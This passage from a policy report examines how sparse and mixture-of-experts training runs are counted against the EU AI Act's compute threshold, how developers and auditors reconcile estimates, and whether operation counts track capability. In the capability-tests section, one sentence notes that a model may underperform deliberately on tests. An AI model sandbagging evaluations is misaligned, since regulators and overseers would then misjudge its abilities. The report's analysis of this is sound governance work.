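Suppose a run would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations without sparsity, 60% of them in the feed-forward networks, and the developer follows Hu and colleagues' schedule. The chips skip half of the feed-forward operations for five sixths of the run, which reduces the total by 0.6 × 1/2 × 5/6 = 25%. The executed count is 0.94 × 10^25, which is below the EU threshold, although the dense-equivalent count is above it. The Commission counts operations performed, so the lower figure applies.

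To get that figure from hardware records, the developer has to treat the sparse and dense phases separately. Suppose the chips run at 40% of their dense peak in the dense phase, complete each sparse step 1.25 times as fast, and execute only 70% as many operations in it. Their utilisation in the sparse phase is then 35% of the dense peak (40% × 1.25 × 0.7). A developer who still assumed six operations per parameter would calculate 50%.

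Multiplying the number of non-zero parameters by six can undercount the operations per token. A developer might prune half of the parameters but still calculate an update for all of them, so that pruned parameters can return. For each stored parameter and token, the chip would then execute an average of one operation in the forward pass, one to pass the correction signal back and two for the update. The total is four, but six operations for each non-zero parameter average only three per stored parameter.

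If the developer only emulates the sparsity, the chips multiply all the zeros and the executed count doesn't fall. The same is true of gradual pruning without hardware support. *The Journey Matters* (2025) studies models that lose parameters during pre-training and uses their average parameter count over the run in its calculations. A model with 10 billion parameters for the first half of its tokens and 5 billion for the second half averages 7.5 billion. On a chip that can't skip the zeros, the executed count is still that of a model with 10 billion parameters throughout.

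### Reconciling the two estimates

Hardware-based and architecture-based estimates often differ by more than the 30% that the Commission allows. Erben and colleagues cite 23 pairs of estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and in some cases by a factor of two. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That test would flag an operation count for DeepSeek-V3 based on total parameters, but it would miss the sparse 8-bit error, which is less than a factor of five and still puts the model on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

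A developer can narrow the gap in five steps:

1. Divide the run into phases in which the number of chips, the precision and the use of sparsity stay the same.
2. For each phase, multiply chips by seconds by the dense peak. The result is a ceiling on the operations the chips can have executed.
3. Calculate the operations from the architecture, using active parameters and including attention.
4. Divide the architecture-based count by the ceiling. If the result is outside 20–60% of the dense peak, look for an error before going further.
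5. Compare this implied utilisation with the measured one, and correct for recomputation, padding and restarts until the remaining difference is well within the margin.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 8,000 H100s for 40 days. The ceiling at 16 bits is 2.73 × 10^25 operations. Performance counters give an HFU of 48%, so the hardware-based estimate is 1.31 × 10^25. The architecture-based estimate is 0.95 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of 35%. According to the records, the developer recalculated every intermediate result, so the hardware-based figure must be multiplied by six eighths, giving 0.98 × 10^25. The two estimates then differ by about 3%, and both are below the EU threshold. Averaging the original estimates would have given 1.13 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

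The size of a gap often points to its cause:

| Hardware-based ÷ architecture-based estimate | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| About 1.33 | Utilisation includes full recomputation |
| About 2 | Sparse peak with a dense utilisation, or an 8-bit peak with a 16-bit utilisation |
| About 4 | Sparse 8-bit peak with a dense 16-bit utilisation |
| 2 to 5 | Share of time busy used as utilisation, or no utilisation applied |
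| Well below 1 | Total parameters used in the architecture-based estimate |

It is less obvious which peak to use when a run mixes precisions. If 80% of a run's operations are 8-bit and 20% are 16-bit, an H100 working at full speed would average about 1,650 trillion operations per second, because each 16-bit operation takes twice as long. When models with different precisions share GPUs, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest number format and accepting an overestimate. If the developer has measured the rate of operations per second, that figure is better because it doesn't require choosing a peak.

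### What an auditor should ask for

Besides details of the architecture, Erben and colleagues want developers to keep the specifications of the cluster for each phase, the training time, the measured utilisation and the method of estimation. They would accept averages for the whole cluster, because logs for every one of 100,000 GPUs would be unmanageable. To detect the errors in this section, an auditor also needs:

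- the peak rate used, with its precision and whether it is dense or sparse
- the definition of utilisation, including which operations it counts and how the developer measured it
- tokens processed per second, and the number of tokens at each sequence length
- the attention software, and whether it skips masked blocks
- the recomputation settings, and the share of filler tokens
- for mixture-of-experts models, the number of experts per token, the capacity factor and the share of tokens dropped
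- for sparse runs, which multiplications used the chip's sparse mode, and for how many steps
- a log of restarts and repeated steps

The developer supplies both estimates, so an auditor can't detect false figures that are consistent with each other by comparing them. Cloud providers' billing records offer an outside check on GPU-hours. Erben and colleagues also suggest inferring hardware use from the energy used in training, which the AI Act already requires developers to document. Neither source shows how many operations the chips executed in each hour, so the auditor still needs evidence of utilisation, such as a short test run of the same training software on the same type of chip.

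## Whether executed operations still track capability

An accurate count of executed operations helps a regulator only if it indicates what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that thresholds rely on three correlations. More training compute goes with lower loss (prediction error), which goes with greater capability, which goes with greater risk. None of these correlations is exact. Sparsity weakens the first, because a mixture-of-experts model can reach the same loss as a dense model with fewer operations.

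### Loss at a fixed number of operations

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied the size of mixture-of-experts models and their share of idle experts while holding fixed the number of training operations, counted by active parameters. When total size could grow freely, loss fell steadily as the share of idle experts rose. The best models with more idle experts stored more parameters but used fewer per token, so the same number of operations covered more training tokens.

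The researchers summarised the results in a formula for the loss:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the share of idle experts. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms and e also appear in the usual formula for dense models, in which loss falls towards a floor as parameters and data increase. The two terms containing S are new, and because of them two runs with the same executed count can end with different losses.

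The saving requires more memory. When Abnar and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, loss fell as the share of idle experts grew, but rose again past a certain point. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses a similar formula and also reports that, at all five budgets it covers, the best sparser models had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and lower loss.

In small-scale experiments for *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI kept eight experts active and varied the total number. To reach a validation loss of 1.5, models with total-to-active expert ratios of 8, 16 and 32 needed 1.69, 1.39 and 1.15 times as many operations, respectively, as a model with a ratio of 48.

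These factors are large enough to change which of two similar models has the higher count. By the simple formula, K2, with a ratio of 48, took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek-V3, with a ratio of 32, took 3.3 × 10^24. Multiplying K2's count by 1.15 gives 3.5 × 10^24, more than DeepSeek-V3's. But a 15% adjustment is only half the error that the European Commission allows in a developer's estimate.

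### Sparse models against dense ones

Moonshot compared sparse models with each other, while *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares them with dense models. The paper, by researchers who work on the Ling models at the Chinese company Ant Group, defines efficiency leverage as the number of operations a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number a sparse model needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of 2 means the sparse model needs half as many operations.

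The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they kept the operations per token constant and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256, so the share of active experts fell from 100% to 0.8%. The models with the lowest share had the lowest loss at every compute budget. The team also worked out suitable learning rates and batch sizes separately for sparse and dense models, which makes it less likely that poor settings held back the dense ones.

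Leverage grew with the training budget too. For experts of roughly the size that worked best, the team's fitted law simplifies to:

leverage = (A + 0.0163)^(1.025 − 0.0761 × log₁₀ C)

A is the share of experts that are active, and C is the number of training operations. When A is 3.1% and C is 10^22, the leverage is about 7.2.

To test the prediction, the team trained Ling-mini-beta, a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model took about seven times as many operations. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on the benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense one. One coding test, HumanEval-Plus, accounts for about a third of that 1.5-point lead. These results are better evidence that the two models are roughly equal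 than that the sparse one is superior.

Other estimates of leverage vary widely. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier report on the Ling models, puts it at about 3 for 10^21 operations and above 3.5 for 10^24. Of two older studies by other groups, one found that the advantage of sparse models shrank beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a fixed amount of training data, which left the sparse models undertrained. The other study found an advantage of more than tenfold, which they explain partly by a sparser design and partly by training settings that its researchers hadn't tuned for each budget.

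### Which dense run a sparse run matches

If a sparse model needs a third of the operations that a dense model needs to reach the same loss, a sparse run of 3.3 × 10^24 operations matches a dense run at the EU threshold of 10^25. The presumption of systemic risk therefore doesn't apply to sparse models trained with between 3.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, although it applies to dense models with the same loss. With a leverage of 7, this range starts at 1.4 × 10^24.

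The next table applies both factors to the open models whose operations were counted earlier with the simple formula. Figures are in units of 10^25 operations, so anything above 1 exceeds the EU threshold.

| Model | Executed count | Matching dense run, leverage 3 | Matching dense run, leverage 7 | Count by total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
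| Kimi K2 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.97 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 32 |

A leverage of 3 puts V4-Pro well above the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 almost exactly on it, and a leverage of 7 puts all five models above it. Even with a leverage of 7, counting by total parameters gives at least two and a half times the operations of the matching dense run. The executed count is therefore too low for comparing these models with dense ones, but counting idle experts in full makes it too high.

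Neither factor is reliable enough at this scale to write into a law. Tian and colleagues' formula gives a leverage of about 14 when extended to 10^25 operations, but the experiments behind it used at most 3 × 10^20, about 1/33,000 of that. Even the Ling-mini-beta test used only about 5 × 10^21.

A regulator would also need to know whether the factor keeps growing as runs get larger. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) derives the best model size for a given budget when some of the model's parameters are zero. In its formulas, sparsity changes only constant multipliers, and the exponents for compute are the same as for dense models. If that also held for idle experts, one correction would work for runs of every size. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't hold, and that a correction that is right at 10^24 operations would be too small at 10^26.

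The effect of sparsity is harder to isolate in the newest models. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The company credits a sparser design together with new forms of attention, better data and better training methods.

### Equal loss and unequal abilities

All these comparisons treat models with the same loss as equally capable. Abnar and colleagues tested that assumption. They found that models with the same loss did about equally well on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, however sparse they were, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension.

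Abnar and colleagues suspect the cause is that a sparse model performs fewer operations per token when it answers. They found that writing out intermediate reasoning, which adds operations, helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. If they are right, the weakness matters less in today's models, which routinely reason at length before answering.

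Ling-mini-beta's scores are also uneven. It scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, while the dense model scored 48.0. On Multi-LogiEval, a test of multi-step logic, it scored 61.3 and the dense model 55.6. On a task like BBH, a leverage of 7 calculated from loss would overstate the sparse model's ability, and the executed count would be less misleading than it appears from the table.

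### Whether the count still tracks spending

Thresholds also use operation counts as a proxy for spending. Sparsity makes this proxy less reliable, because idle experts still take up memory and the chips have to exchange more data. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as the number of experts rises, the router calculates more scores, the chips load more parameters, and large matrix multiplications break up into small, inefficient ones. Moonshot stopped at a sparsity ratio of 48 for similar reasons, although its experiments showed further gains from sparsity.

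DeepSeek-V3's utilisation was 41%, which is ordinary for a language model. This suggests that executed operations have tracked spending so far, although most of the arithmetic was 8-bit. A developer's bill for the same executed count may differ by a factor of two or three in either direction, but differences in utilisation among dense models can change it as much. A count based on total parameters would track spending far less closely.

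### Keeping the count and moving the line

Heim and Koessler defend the executed count as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, with tests then determining what safety measures those models need. They regard gains in efficiency as ordinary technical progress, not evasion, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

A developer close to the threshold can, however, change the method by adding experts and cutting active parameters. The evidence on leverage shows that this can lower the operation count without raising the loss. The extra memory and communication limit how far a developer can take this, and most large open models are already very sparse, so they have much of the saving. Moonshot's factor of 1.15 between sparsity ratios of 32 and 48 gives a rough idea of the saving that remains.

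Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler think the reference to hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper computing doesn't change what a given number of operations can achieve. Chips that skip zeros are an exception because they reduce the number of operations executed.

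It is less clear which way the threshold should move. To keep covering models as capable as a dense model trained with 10^25 operations, the Commission would have to lower it to about 3.3 × 10^24 for sparse models with a leverage of 3. Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising it to 10^26 so that it selects the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that regulators could examine properly. They think 10^25 now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

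The two directions follow from different aims. If the aim is to find the most advanced models of the day, sparsity does little harm as long as leading developers all use it, because each gains a similar advantage and the order by executed operations stays roughly the same. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports this aim, because it refers to the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of ability. If the aim is to catch every model that can do something dangerous, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The difficulty, as Heim and Koessler point out, is that a lower threshold would bring many smaller developers under the rules and give the regulator more models to oversee.

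Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also describe the option of tying it to the largest known training runs, for example at a tenth of their size. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise recommends that every threshold come with a mechanism for updating it.

### The case against fixed operation counts

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) approaches thresholds through an old debate in computer science about whether bigger is always better. Heim and Koessler say Hooker doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she overlooks the limited role of thresholds as a first filter and misdescribes some existing rules, though they agree that compute is a very crude proxy.

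Research on sparse models supports the warning about obsolescence. The threshold was chosen with dense models in mind, and some sparse models below it now perform as well as dense models above it. The difference in compute depends on designs that change every year. This is a good argument against leaving the threshold at 10^25 indefinitely, but a weaker one against counting executed operations, because a dense-equivalent count would also go out of date and has larger errors for today's models.

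Sparsity is one of several things that weaken the link between operations and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, a larger factor than most estimates for sparsity. Erben and colleagues add that models now gain ability by reasoning longer when they answer, and the training count leaves out the compute this uses. They still call training compute the best proxy available before a model is released.

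In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on the system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that thresholds are the best tool for limiting the burden of regulation. Cohere develops AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the rules. Its primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on Hooker's essay but grants that outsiders can verify a compute figure and apply it to very different systems.

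### Other measures

Heim and Koessler made a preliminary ranking of possible measures, from which the next table takes four.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
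| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |

#### Total parameters

A threshold of 500 billion total parameters would cover Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which fall below the EU threshold when only executed operations are counted. It would also cover a model of that size that its developer had barely trained. But it would miss a dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, even though training it takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

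Developers could get under such a threshold by pruning parameters after training, which Heim and Koessler note doesn't necessarily make a model less capable. Adding experts doesn't necessarily improve a model, and Tian and colleagues conclude that neither total nor active parameters alone reliably predict performance. A threshold on total parameters multiplied by training tokens would exclude barely trained models, but this calculation produces the inflated figures in the last column of the earlier table.

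#### Effective compute

Effective compute is the training compute a model would have needed without efficiency improvements. When sparsity is the only improvement, effective compute is the executed count multiplied by the leverage. Applying the threshold to effective compute would cover sparse models whose executed counts fall below the threshold even though they match dense models above it. It would also wrongly cover models whose low loss doesn't carry over to the abilities that matter, as with the reading comprehension results.

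The main problem is that developers could dispute the leverage figure. A sparse run of 2 × 10^24 operations has an effective compute of 0.6 × 10^25 with a leverage of 3 and 1.4 × 10^25 with a leverage of 7, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. Measuring the leverage directly would mean training a matching dense model, which takes several times as many operations as the original run. Developers would have to extrapolate from small models, and they could make the leverage look small by choosing an unusually good dense model for the comparison. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure performance when calculating it, and checking the result could expose a developer's trade secrets.

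#### Capability tests

Tests measure what a model can do, whatever its architecture. A threshold based on them would cover an efficient sparse model with a low executed count and exclude a large model that turned out to be weak. It could wrongly cover a model that had seen the test questions during training. Missing a capable model is more worrying, because failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can choose favourable tests or build models that underperform on them, and a model may also underperform deliberately.

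Tests also come too late to replace a compute threshold, since developers can't run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. The two work better together. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which might reveal under-reporting. For this check, regulators would need to compare sparse models with other sparse models. If they used dense models for comparison, an honestly reported sparse model with a leverage of 7 would look as if its developer had hidden six sevenths of its training compute.

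### Designating a model below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 operations if it has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's number of parameters, the quality and quantity of its training data, its training compute, its types of input and output, its capabilities and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

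The Annex XIII criterion doesn't distinguish active parameters from total ones, so the Commission can consider idle experts without counting operations that no chip performed. Kimi K2's executed operation count is about a third of the threshold, but its trillion total parameters would be a reason to look at its test results and number of users. Size alone wouldn't justify a designation, because the Commission has to show that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.
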